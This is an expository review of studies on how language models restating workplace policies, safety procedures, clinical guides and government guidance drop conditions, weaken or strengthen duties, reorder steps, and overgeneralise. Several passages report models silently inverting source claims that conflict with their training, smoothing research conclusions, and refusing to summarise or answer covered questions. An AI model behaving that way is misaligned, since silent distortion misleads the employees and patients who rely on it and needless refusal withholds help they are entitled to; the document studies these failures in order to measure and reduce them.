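Translating a rule into formal logic forces a model to commit itself on deontic force, which makes errors easy to see. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had models translate complaint-handling rules from an Australian telecommunications code. One clause lets a supplier close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. With an early version of the prompt, a model produced this:

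> complaint, customer consents ⇒ [O] close complaint

The arrow means that the conclusion holds if the conditions before it are met, and [O] marks an obligation. So the supplier would have to close every complaint as soon as the customer consented. The correct label is [P], for permission.

Horner and colleagues did not see this error again with later prompts. In the experiments they report, the models labelled every item correctly as an obligation, permission or prohibition. But some translations included too many or too few conditions, and some joined alternatives with "and" instead of "or". At most 81% of a model's rules fully matched an expert's version, and the models recovered at most 69% of the expert's rules. These figures somewhat understate the models' performance, because the scoring penalised valid rules that the expert had not written down.

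Mistakes of force therefore look easier to prevent than mistakes in conditions, at least when the prompt asks for a label, but a workplace assistant's prompt normally asks for a short, helpful answer. The logic also has no label for a recommendation, so these results don't show whether models preserve "should".

### The lack of direct tests

There appears to be no published study that has models summarise laws, regulations or workplace policies and counts how often "must" becomes "should" or "may". Several projects test related skills. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gives models 6,232 tasks that involve applying rules to cases, and the best score on one hard set of numerical questions was only 44.4%. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) has models check whether "shall", "should" and "may" suit the clauses they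 appear in, but it doesn't test whether models use the wrong verb in their own writing. In the Quebec insurance study, Beauchemin and colleagues had no separate category for changes in how binding a rule is, so they would probably have counted a weakened duty as "confusion" along with other mismatches.

Some rewriting tools change the verb deliberately. *ImReq* (2026) describes software that improves engineering requirements, partly by adding "shall" to sentences that have no such verb. This makes a sentence clearer but also turns it into a duty, which the writer may not have intended. The tool shows the user a score for how similar the old and new versions are. *ImReq* warns that a high score can't rule out an inserted "not" or a changed number, so the user makes the final decision.

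Medicine offers indirect evidence, because many clinical guidelines grade their recommendations as strong or weak. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* raises the concern that models may present weak recommendations as definitive advice. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-4o-mini was right on 94% of recommendations from American heart guidelines. Of its 158 errors, 115 concerned weak positive recommendations, though the errors were not necessarily overstatements. *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* reports a shift towards stronger advice. When the evidence was very uncertain, a model tended to draft conditional recommendations where the expert panel had stayed neutral. However, the model was drafting from research evidence, not restating an existing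 rule.

### Order, prohibition and responsibility in safety procedures

Changing the order of the steps can make a restated safety procedure wrong even if each instruction is as strong as in the original. Lockout procedures, for example, keep a machine switched off while someone works on it. Under the safety rule, the technician should isolate the supply, lock it off and then test it. If the technician tests before locking off, a colleague could reconnect the power between the two steps.

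The rule conveys this order only through the sequence of its words. Read strictly, "isolated, locked off and tested dead" requires all three steps before the guard opens but does not say which comes first. "Isolate, test and lock off the supply before opening the guard" would therefore satisfy a strict reader, and also any software that translates the rule into ordinary logic, where "A and B and C" means the same in any order. To catch the change, a checker would have to represent time:

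> isolate < lock off < test < open

Here "<" means "happens before". An employer could prevent the problem by numbering the steps in the authoritative text.

The safety rule also forbids something until a condition is met. In the notation that Horner and colleagues use, with [F] for a prohibition, it has two parts:

> guard closed ⇒ [F] open guard
>
> isolated, locked off, tested dead ⇒ [P] open guard

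The second part overrides the first once all three steps are complete. "You can open the guard once the supply has been isolated, locked off and tested dead" states only the permission and leaves the reader to infer the prohibition. One translation in the telecommunications study had the same fault, as it listed four cases in which the supplier may close a complaint but omitted the rule against closing it otherwise. "When opening the guard, make sure the supply is isolated, locked off and tested dead" is more dangerous, because a technician could follow it by checking the supply with the guard already open.

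A model can also drop a prohibition while keeping the positive instruction that goes with it. In an example from *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a doctor's discharge instructions told a patient to stop taking atenolol because metoprolol had replaced it. The model's version mentioned that the patient had started metoprolol but left out the instruction to stop atenolol, so a patient following that version might take both drugs. Similarly, when a workplace procedure replaces one cleaning chemical with another, a model could leave out the instruction to stop using the old one.

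A paraphrase can also change who is responsible for a step. The safety rule does not specify who isolates the supply. An assistant that answers "Isolate the supply, lock it off and test it dead" gives all three tasks to whoever asked, who may be a machine operator with no electrical training. If it answers "Check that the supply has been isolated", everyone may assume that somebody else has done it. To guard against this, the ISO standard says that each requirement must name who or what is responsible. *Procedural Knowledge Ontology (PKO)* (2025) sets out a way to store procedures as structured data, which can link each step to the level of expertise, protective equipment and padlocks it needs. An assistant that used such records could tell the operator to call an electrician.

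*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial plants, points out that a model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure or exceeds the authority delegated to the person taking it. A test that scores only the diagnosis would miss this.

### Tests on clinical and industrial procedures

The closest test of restated procedures for staff comes from *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines* (Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026), in which GPT-4 rewrote 20 hospital guides to preparing and giving injectable medicines. Nurses are the main users of these guides in the UK's National Health Service. The researchers told the model to make the text clearer without altering its content, and three intensive care pharmacists then compared 153 subsections with the originals.

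At least one pharmacist found an omission in 20% of the subsections, a change in meaning in 12% and an addition in 5%. In one change, "hypotension" (low blood pressure) became "hypertension" (high blood pressure), and in another, "mg/mL" (a concentration) became "mg" (an amount). The pharmacists also noted changes of force or certainty, including a weakened safety warning and wording that made a side effect sound probable rather than possible, but Jones and colleagues do not say how many there were. They found that the names and order of the medicines had not changed, but they do not report checking the order of steps.

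All three pharmacists flagged the same omission in only eight subsections, and they never all flagged the same change in meaning. So at least one of them did not flag the switch from low to high blood pressure, which is plainly an error.

The safeguard in the prompt did not work reliably either. The researchers told GPT-4 to keep the similarity between the old and new text above 0.9, which the model had no means of calculating, and three of the 20 guides measured below that level. The researchers also caused some of the omissions themselves, because they misread earlier advice and told the model to remove the sizes of infusion bags. Six of the pharmacists' 12 comments about omissions from the dilution instructions concerned bag volume.

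The pharmacists did rate the new version easier to understand in 26 of 60 comparisons and the original in 11, though they noted that some of the gain came from leaving information out. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the error rates may not apply to current models.

*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a more favourable result for summaries of expert advice on rehabilitation after knee injuries. Ratings of the models' summaries did not differ significantly from ratings of the experts' own. The study was small, however, and it warns against treating the result as proof that models and experts summarise equally well.

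Industrial studies give less detail about what changes. In *SEBRAG*, Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions on a light aircraft's maintenance manual to compare ordinary RAG answers with answers that copied a span of the manual. Software scored each answer from 0 to 1 for consistency with the retrieved passages. With Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary answers scored 0.84 and copied answers 0.94. When the researchers made sure that the right passage was among those retrieved, the scores were 0.92 and 0.94, so rewording alone probably accounts for only a small part of the original gap. The paper does not list the errors, so we can't tell whether any answer reordered steps or weakened a warning.

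In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), experts reviewed answers about composite manufacturing and its equipment. They found several critical errors in GPT-4o's answers on safety-related settings, and fewer in a specialised assistant's answers. This shows that a general model can give dangerous advice about machinery, but it doesn't show that the errors came from restating a correct procedure.

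Some developers avoid restating procedures. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (2025) describes a tool for aircraft maintenance that finds tasks in a certified manual and leaves the text unchanged. In an evaluation that included ten licensed technicians, the tool found the right task more than 90% of the time and cut search time from minutes to seconds.

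## Missing conditions and exceptions

A restatement that leaves out a condition or an exception usually covers more people than the rule does, as the misleading answer about leave did. How many employees this affects depends on the workforce. Leaving out the sentence about agency workers could mislead half the people who ask in a warehouse where half the staff come from an agency, but it may mislead nobody in a small accountancy firm.

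Omissions can also make a rule stricter. If an answer leaves out HR's power to waive the notice period, a parent whose baby arrives six weeks early, and who hasn't yet given notice, may conclude that they have lost the leave. Shortened to "Do not open the guard", the safety rule would forbid any maintenance behind the guard.

The table shows four ways in which a shorter version of the leave rule can mislead.

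| Loss | Restatement | Whom it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A condition | "Unless you're an agency worker, you can take up to 16 weeks' parental leave with 28 days' written notice." | Someone with 11 months' service |
| An exception | "With 12 months' continuous service and 28 days' written notice, you can take up to 16 weeks' parental leave." | An agency worker who has been on site for two years |
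| A definition | "The first 10 weeks are at full pay." | A salesperson who earns a third of their income in commission, if the policy defines full pay as basic salary |
| A condition's place in the answer | "Yes, you can take 16 weeks' parental leave." Two paragraphs later: "You need 12 months' continuous service." | Someone with 11 months' service who stops at the first line |

A definition is easy to lose because it is often on a different page from the rule. The assistant can copy "full pay" exactly but omit its definition, leaving the salesperson with the wrong figure. In the last row, a comparison of outcomes would find no drift because the answer as a whole matches the rule, but the part that a hurried employee reads does not.

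### Evidence from scientific summaries

The largest study of this kind of loss concerns science rather than rules. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They called a conclusion generalised if it did at least one of three things:

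- applied a finding to a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", without saying how many or which people (linguists call such a statement a generic)
- put the finding in the present tense
- recommended an action

The researchers then compared how many summaries and how many originals had a generalised conclusion. When simply asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, for example, Llama 3.3 70B generalised in 89 summaries, while only 20 of the abstracts did, which gives an overgeneralisation rate of 69%. The rate ranged from 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the model and the prompt, and was at most 20% for the Claude models.

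One example closely resembles a benefit rule. The original abstract reported that a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

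People can shorten a text without this loss. Specialists had summarised the same 100 full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the specialists'. The specialists were writing for other experts, though, and a busy HR officer might not do as well.

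When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about 1.9 times those under a plain request. DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralisation rose from 26% to 67%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, where temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. An employer that builds its own assistant can usually choose this setting, but staff who use a public chatbot often can't.

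Only part of this applies to workplace rules. The closest match is the change from a limited group to a whole category, since "employees with 12 months' continuous service" can become "employees" in the same way. It was also the most common change. Among GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the 200 abstracts, 51 widened the group, 41 changed the past tense to the present and five turned a description into a recommendation. Policies are already in the present tense, so the tense change has no real equivalent there. In one of the study's examples, DeepSeek kept the limit to adults with obesity and changed little more than "was associated" to "is associated". A policy summary that kept the limits equally well would contain no error, so the range of 26% to 73% probably overstates how often the same models would widen a rule.

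Overgeneralizing does more harm when restating a rule than when summarizing a study. A broad scientific claim may turn out to be true even if the study didn't establish it, but "employees can take 16 weeks" is false if even one employee doesn't qualify.

### Tests of newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a later survey, found that ChatGPT-5 still preferred generics for reporting science, while the people surveyed disliked them. The survey measured preferences rather than summaries, so it shows only that the tendency could persist.

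In a larger test from October 2026, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett checked research reports by seven recent systems for conclusions that were broader or firmer than the cited documents warranted. A model collected the evidence for and against each conclusion and scored the mismatch from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially misleading. For every system and every set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more. The share was 23% to 32% for OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

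Combining dozens of sources is harder than restating one leave policy, and some of these errors were not drift, because Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and can't have been restating the rest. Still, the results suggest that better models haven't solved the problem. They also show that choosing a model by its reputation is risky. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for its restraint, but both Claude models in the newer test overstated more often than both OpenAI models.

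### Plain language and specific reminders

Employers often want answers in plain language, but simplifying an answer can remove meanings as well as jargon. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) asked five models to define words with several meanings, such as "bat". They counted a definition as complete if it gave every meaning, mentioned that there were others, or asked for the context. Depending on the model, 69–84% of ordinary definitions were complete. This fell to 22–44% when the prompt asked for simple language, and to 1–16% when it asked for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old.

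Ordinary words in policies also have several meanings. "Holiday" can mean annual leave or a public holiday, and "service" can mean time with the company or time in the current job. The study used single words without context, which a policy usually supplies, so the drop would probably be smaller at work.

A short reminder recovered much of the loss. Adding "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning" raised Llama 4 Maverick's completeness by 39 percentage points under the simple-language prompt. But the same reminder lowered GPT-4o mini's completeness by 17 points under the ordinary prompt, so developers need to test such reminders on the model they use.

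*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the supplied material covered only in part, also found that a one-sentence instruction had a large effect. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding an instruction to stay within the material reduced that to zero. The same instruction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 90% to 6%, but the model then withheld information on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

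These results and the failed request for accuracy suggest that an instruction works better when it names the likely fault. For an HR assistant, "State every length-of-service requirement and every excluded group" is more promising than "be accurate", although none of these studies tested it.

### Exceptions in long policies

Exceptions are harder to handle than simple conditions because they change the effect of another rule, which may be several pages away. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a safety policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, and asked them to list every rule that the chatbot had broken. At the first level, policies had an average of about 16 rules, which the model could apply separately. The second level added exceptions, which could waive other rules, and conditional rules, which could make other rules stricter, bringing the average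 to about 29 rules.

GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level and 35.3% at the second. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 58.1% to 30.4%. The exceptions can't explain the whole drop, because longer policies also give a model more chances to make a mistake. In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 one rule at a time, along with the relevant parts of the policy, and it scored 47.8% at the first level and 51.5% at the second. The main difficulty therefore seems to be working out which exception applies to which rule. An employer can remove much of that work by putting each exception next to the rule it modifies.

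Most models' errors at the second level involved exceptions, and a common error was applying an exception that didn't fit. The model matched a phrase in the conversation to the exception and missed other details that ruled it out. With the leave rule, an employee might mention that an agency recruited them three years ago for a permanent job. An assistant making the same mistake would tell them that agency workers are not eligible, even though the company employs this person directly.

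These results apply only loosely to paraphrase drift, because the models were judging conversations rather than restating rules, and other models had written the policies. But an assistant that can't tell when an exception applies is unlikely to know when it can safely leave that exception out.

### Unconditional answers in the answer key

Tests of policy questions can contain answers with missing conditions. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which systems apply written rules to cases. Two of their examples, both about employment, come from ConditionalQA, which requires answers to include any conditions.

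In the first, an employer announces 25 redundancies without running a full consultation, and the question is whether it is acceptable not to hold one. The stored answer is an unconditional "yes", but the guidance supplied with the question advises employers always to consult and warns that redundancies without consultation "will almost certainly be unfair". Xiao and Cai did not replace the answer with "no", because the employer might have consulted some staff and the case leaves out facts that affect the legal threshold. Under the stored answer, a model would gain marks for saying "yes" and lose them for giving a careful conditional answer.

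The second concerns who can accompany a worker to a grievance meeting. The guidance allows a colleague or a union representative, and sometimes a family member or an adviser from Citizens Advice, "depending on the HR procedure where you work". Whether an answer needs that condition depends on the question. It does if the worker simply asks who can come, but one question already includes the condition by asking who else can come if the HR policy allows it. The stored answer repeated the condition anyway, so the benchmark penalised the shorter, better answer.

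An unconditional "yes" can be correct. Xiao and Cai chose not to change one that answered whether someone could request permission to appeal, even though time limits and procedures applied. That answer is correct but incomplete for someone who has missed the deadline. They picked their cases deliberately, and no legal specialists reviewed them, so the audit can't be used to estimate an error rate. It is still a reason for employers to check the stored answers before relying on a vendor's benchmark score.

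### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's public chatbot, is one of the few systems with published measurements of how well it restates official rules. It is not a workplace tool, but it answers questions that staff also take to HR, about childcare support, income tax and the State Pension. According to the October 2025 record from DSIT, the UK science and technology department, the system turns existing guidance into concise answers to users' questions. At that time it used Claude Sonnet 4 and searched about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 pages. It split pages at their headings, which helps keep a rule and its qualifications together if the page puts them under the same heading.

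The main results come from Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which covers two pilots:

| Pilot | Users | Questions | Review of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 10,136 | 23,838 | Manual scoring of 1,084 question-and-answer pairs |
| App, over four weeks | 641 | 2,670 | Review of answers to 1,338 questions within the system's scope |

Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The Government Digital Service credits the rise to its data scientists' work and better underlying models, but it doesn't separate the two effects or say which sample produced the 90%.

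Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Those that failed often did so because they addressed only part of the question. The headline figure therefore covers completeness as well as truth, so the misleading leave answer should fail this test even though it passes a faithfulness check.

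The published results don't show what the partial answers left out. They may have omitted a condition that changed the outcome, or only the answer to the second half of a two-part question. Some were deliberate, because GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer when the published guidance doesn't fully cover a question, as Government Digital Service explains in its account of the system's development. The account lists factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria, so the team could presumably publish a figure for each. The completeness figure would be more useful to an employer deciding whether to trust such a system with leave rules.

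The automated part of the assessment may have missed some omissions. According to its record, DSIT used language models as judges, including for factual recall, and such judges are weak at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. They also cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, which supports keeping human experts in the assessment.

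User ratings can't be relied on to detect missing conditions, because someone who doesn't know a condition exists has no reason to mark an answer down for leaving it out. In the app pilot's survey, which had 45 responses, 73% found the chatbot useful, but they may not have noticed if its answers left out conditions.

*Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions between a quiet release in March and the official launch on 14 May 2026. It also reports that performance matched the recent pilot, in which 88% of questions within scope were answered. At that rate, and with an average accuracy of 90%, about 1,300 answers would have fallen short of the standard in those seven weeks if all 15,000 questions were within scope. Most were probably harmless, but people would still have regularly received incomplete answers.

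### The tax tests

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, independently tested the chatbot with common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the results.

The first answer was good. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, the chatbot gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, warned that other factors might still require a return, and explained other ways the tax might be collected.

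The chatbot's second answer was wrong. Asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, it said no. Tax law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the increase in the house's value.

The third answer began with a general statement and qualified it later. A person with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment, and the chatbot replied, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." Repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000. Someone with the same pension and £3,000 in rental income would have £36,000 and would have to repay. The answer then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but a person who read only the first line would have missed this.

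LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was lower than 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. It published no score. The two sets of results are compatible, because accuracy on one topic can be lower than the average across all topics. Tax was also among the most popular topics after the quiet release. According to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), the tax lawyer Dan Neidle also reported misleading answers about capital gains tax and the eligibility thresholds for tax-free childcare, a benefit that many working parents might ask HR about. An employer running a similar trial should therefore ask for results by topic and look first at the topics with the most conditions.

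Some of these errors may come from the chatbot's source, guidance that already simplifies the law. Scholars call such simplification "simplexity" when it makes complex law look simple. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), a magazine account of the same tests, notes that the chatbot doesn't draw on the tax authority's more detailed manuals. Without a record of the passages the model received, nobody outside the project can tell whether they lacked the rule on gifts or the model left it out.

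The Open Data Institute, a UK research body, compared general chatbots' answers with official sources and found that the chatbots attempted every question, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

### Counting omissions in answers about privacy policies

*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* counted omissions in a chatbot's answers about website privacy policies. In the study, 22 people asked 368 questions, and the researchers read every answer. They found omissions in 12, or about 3%. They counted another eight answers separately as too generic, such as one that told users they could withdraw consent by changing "certain settings". An employee would regard many of those as omissions too, and adding all eight brings the share to just over 5%.

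This is far below the 20% of subsections in which pharmacists found omissions in GPT-4's rewritten hospital guides. A full rewrite has more details to preserve than a reply to one question, and three pharmacists reading for clinical risk will notice more than a researcher reading for general quality.

The researchers then added retrieval and put 339 of the questions to the chatbot again. Omissions fell from 12 to five, but the new version answered only 196 questions, so the omission rate barely changed, from 3.3% to 2.6%. Those five omissions also had a different cause. They happened because the search missed some of the user rights or third parties listed in the policy, not because of paraphrase drift.

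The other 143 questions got a reply saying that there wasn't enough information. That reply was right for 45 of them, because the policy didn't cover the subject, and acceptable for another 42, where the policy was vague. Thirteen failed because the software had captured only part of the policy. In the remaining 43, the search had missed the relevant passage or the question required a reading of the whole policy. One person asked about security measures and got no answer, although the policy listed firewalls, encryption and access controls. A cautious assistant can therefore avoid leaving out conditions but fail to answer questions that the policy covers.

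### Links and clarifying questions

Supporters of short answers can reasonably say that few employees want to read a whole policy in a chat window. An HR officer would also answer briefly and point to the document. On this view, a link to the policy provides whatever the short answer leaves out, and a clarifying question settles any doubt about the employee's circumstances. The cases above can be used to test both remedies.

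| Case | Would a link be enough? | Would a clarifying question help? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank interest | Yes, because the answer gives the threshold and mentions other factors | Hardly needed |
| Winter fuel payment | Only if the person reads past "No" | Yes: "Do you have any other taxable income?" |
| Gifted house | Probably not, because the answer gives no sign that anything is missing | Only if the system recognises that a gift can count as a disposal |
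| Redundancy consultation | Yes, if the person opens it, because the guidance contradicts the answer | Yes: "Has the employer consulted anyone?" |
| Parental leave at 11 months' service | Only if the employee suspects that there is a service requirement | Yes: "How long have you worked here?" |

A link works best when the answer has already named the fact that matters. The bank interest answer did this, so anyone unsure about the "other factors" would know what to look for. The gifted house answer was a flat "no", so people would have no reason to open the guidance.

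Automatic checks may not detect that a qualification comes too late. Neither of the improved methods that Fox and colleagues tested could detect that a fact was missing from its proper place in a clinical note if it appeared elsewhere in the note. Similarly, a checker that searches the whole winter fuel answer for the threshold would find it and pass the answer, although the first line is unsafe on its own.

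Clarifying questions deal with this better, because the system asks before it answers. GOV.UK Chat gained them after the website pilot, in which it couldn't confidently answer some questions because of how people had worded them. They were meant to resolve such ambiguity, and the reported benefit is the 88% answer rate. But the winter fuel question was clear and only lacked one fact. A system that asks only when the wording is unclear will answer a question like that without asking for the missing fact.

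A model can request a missing fact only if it identifies that the rule depends on it. A model that drops the service requirement from its answer may have treated it as unimportant, in which case it won't request the employee's length of service either. An employer could list the deciding facts for each important rule instead of relying on the model to identify them. For the leave rule, these are length of service, type of contract and date of notice.

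Test designers haven't settled when a system should ask for missing information. In another of Xiao and Cai's examples, from a benchmark called ShARC, two records contain the same question about eligibility for a benefit. The rule requires Native American status, which the applicant hasn't mentioned. The stored answer is a question about that status in one record and "No" in the other. Asking seems better because nothing the model can see rules the applicant out, but a system that always asked would be marked wrong on one of the two records.

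When Flanagan, who writes for the consumer group Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax, it replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, the chatbot said its response hadn't met its content guidelines and suggested rephrasing. Declining to give tax advice may be sensible, but a request to rephrase doesn't tell the person which fact is missing.

For a rule with only a few conditions, the assistant may not need to ask anything. It can state them:

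> You can take up to 16 weeks' parental leave, the first 10 at full pay, if you have 12 months' continuous service and give 28 days' written notice. Agency workers aren't eligible. HR may waive the notice period if your baby arrives early.

This version has 43 words, the same number as the misleading leave answer, so the service requirement could have been included without making the answer longer. Putting the condition first, as in "If you have 12 months' continuous service, you can take...", would also protect an employee who reads only the first line. Clarifying questions are more useful for rules with a dozen conditions, where a full statement would be too long to read and most conditions would not affect the person asking.

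## Rules replaced by the model's expectations, and errors from repeated rewriting

Drift can also occur when a model replaces an unusual rule with the usual one, or when it works from an earlier restatement that had already changed the rule. These two causes have little to do with length.

### Unusual rules

Suppose the employer with the 16-week leave rule is in the United States, where the FMLA grants 12 weeks. The phrase "12 weeks" probably appears near "parental leave" many times in the model's training text, and the model draws on those patterns as well as on the policy when it writes an answer. It usually gives the policy's figure. If it instead writes "You can take up to 12 weeks' parental leave", an employee who relies on that answer loses four weeks.

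This kind of error is hard to spot because the wrong figure looks more normal than the right one. An employee who reads "61 weeks" will probably check the policy, but may not check "12 weeks" because friends at other companies get the same. An HR officer who reviews the answers may also expect 12 weeks.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models summarise a document less faithfully when it conflicts with what they learned in training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each. The two documents in a pair differed only in their main claim, which agreed with the model's training in one and conflicted with it in the other. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study, so that nothing else about the document looked unreliable.

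Another model then sorted the summaries into eight classes. The invented examples here show how each class might look if a model that expects 12 weeks restated the leave rule.

| Class | Possible answer about leave |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "You can take up to 16 weeks." |
| Faithful, with a separate disclaimer | "You can take up to 16 weeks. Note: this is more than most employers offer." |
| Hedging | "The policy claims that you can take up to 16 weeks." |
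| Editorial labelling | "The policy mistakenly gives 16 weeks." |
| Partial summary, then a correction | "The policy mentions 16 weeks. However, parental leave is 12 weeks." |
| Reframing as fiction or hypothesis | "In this sample policy, staff would get 16 weeks." |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this policy." |
| Silent inversion | "You can take up to 12 weeks." |

Only the first two classes counted as faithful. The last class covers summaries that report the opposite of the source, so a changed figure fits it loosely. In both cases, though, the reader gets no sign of the change.

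All 22 model versions were less faithful to the conflicting documents than to the agreeable ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It summarized 99% of the agreeable documents faithfully and 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Larger models tended to do worse. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 7.2 points in the small version and 26.1 in the large one.

The type of failure matters as much as the rate, because a refusal inconveniences an employee but doesn't mislead anyone. On documents that contained health or scientific misinformation or social bias, one version of the open model Tulu 3 silently inverted the claim in 46.9% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.3% and refused in 46.6%.

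Zahraei and colleagues trace much of this to the later stages of training. After Tulu 3 was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the share of its summaries of these sensitive documents that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The researchers suggest that such training penalises a model heavily for repeating a harmful claim and only lightly for a poor summary.

A leave policy contains nothing of that kind, so the headline figures are a poor guide to HR answers. The study's documents on plain facts and mathematics are a closer match. One test, in which models answered with a single sentence drawn from the document, is also closer to what an HR assistant does. For 19 open models, the average gap was 30.6 points on the sensitive documents, 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on subjects where the models had no strong expectations.

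### A smaller effect in a second study

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, found a much smaller problem. They gave nine open models sets of short structured facts about Czech and Slovak life and had them express each set in a sentence or two, in four languages. Some facts were true, and others had a name, place or date swapped for a wrong one. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness averaged 4.49 for the true facts and 4.44 for the false ones. For the largest models, the averages were 4.94 and 4.92.

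A small difference in average scores can still reflect some serious errors. The exact gap was 0.049 points, which would result if one more output in about 80 scored 1 instead of 5. Kochelka and colleagues found a few clear cases. Llama 4 Scout was told to preserve every value exactly, but when given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, it wrote the true date, 1620. A model makes the same error when it writes 12 weeks for a rule that says 16.

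The size of the effect also depended on which model did the scoring. The gap was more than three times as large, at 0.177, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge, but DeepSeek's scores matched human scores less closely than did those of the judge the researchers relied on. An employer that uses a model to look for this kind of drift should first compare the model's judgments with human ones.

The two studies can be reconciled. The Czech and Slovak facts were obscure, and even the best model sorted true, altered and fictional ones correctly only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models therefore often had no strong expectation to put in place of the input. Zahraei and colleagues likewise found almost no gap where models had no firm view.

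### How far a policy resembles a false claim

A 16-week policy may be unusual, but it doesn't contradict any fact, and a model's training text includes many employers with different rules. The model may assign a higher probability to 12 weeks, but there is no reason for it to treat 16 as a mistake. The small effects above are therefore probably the better guide for ordinary differences in generosity.

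A model may be more likely to change a term that looks like a legal error. If a policy refers to "your statutory 16 weeks" because a state grants that much, a model that associates statutory leave with the federal 12 weeks might change the 16 to 12. Recent changes in the law create a similar risk. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) gives an example from Chinese inheritance law. The earlier statute let the descendants of a child who had already died inherit in that child's place. The current Civil Code extends this to the children of a brother or sister who has died. A model trained on years of commentary about the earlier statute could restate the new rule as the older, narrower one.

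Models may be more likely to change safety procedures, because some of these procedures forbid what most people would expect to be right. A procedure for work in tanks might forbid staff from going in to rescue a collapsed colleague, since the same gas could overcome the rescuer. A model that has learned to encourage people to help the injured might soften that prohibition. Neither study tested a case like this or used workplace rules.

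Telling the model to follow the document had mixed results. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, an explicit instruction to be faithful raised faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points across 15 models but lowered it in five of them. One of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often stayed faithful by reporting the document's claim and adding a separate disclaimer. The instruction prohibited adding any opinion or judgement, which ruled out the disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on one group of sensitive documents fell by 26.3 points. Kochelka and colleagues told their models to treat the data as authoritative, and the average score changed by only 0.012 points. An HR assistant's prompt could instead allow a separate note when a term looks unusual, so that the model can flag the term without changing the rule.

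### Handbooks altered to defeat memory

The benchmark in *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) has a setting closer to the workplace. In its 65 tasks, 13 of them in HR, an AI agent handles routine work at a fictional company. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails and updating spreadsheets. The company's handbook, 20 to 124 pages long, governs what the agent may do.

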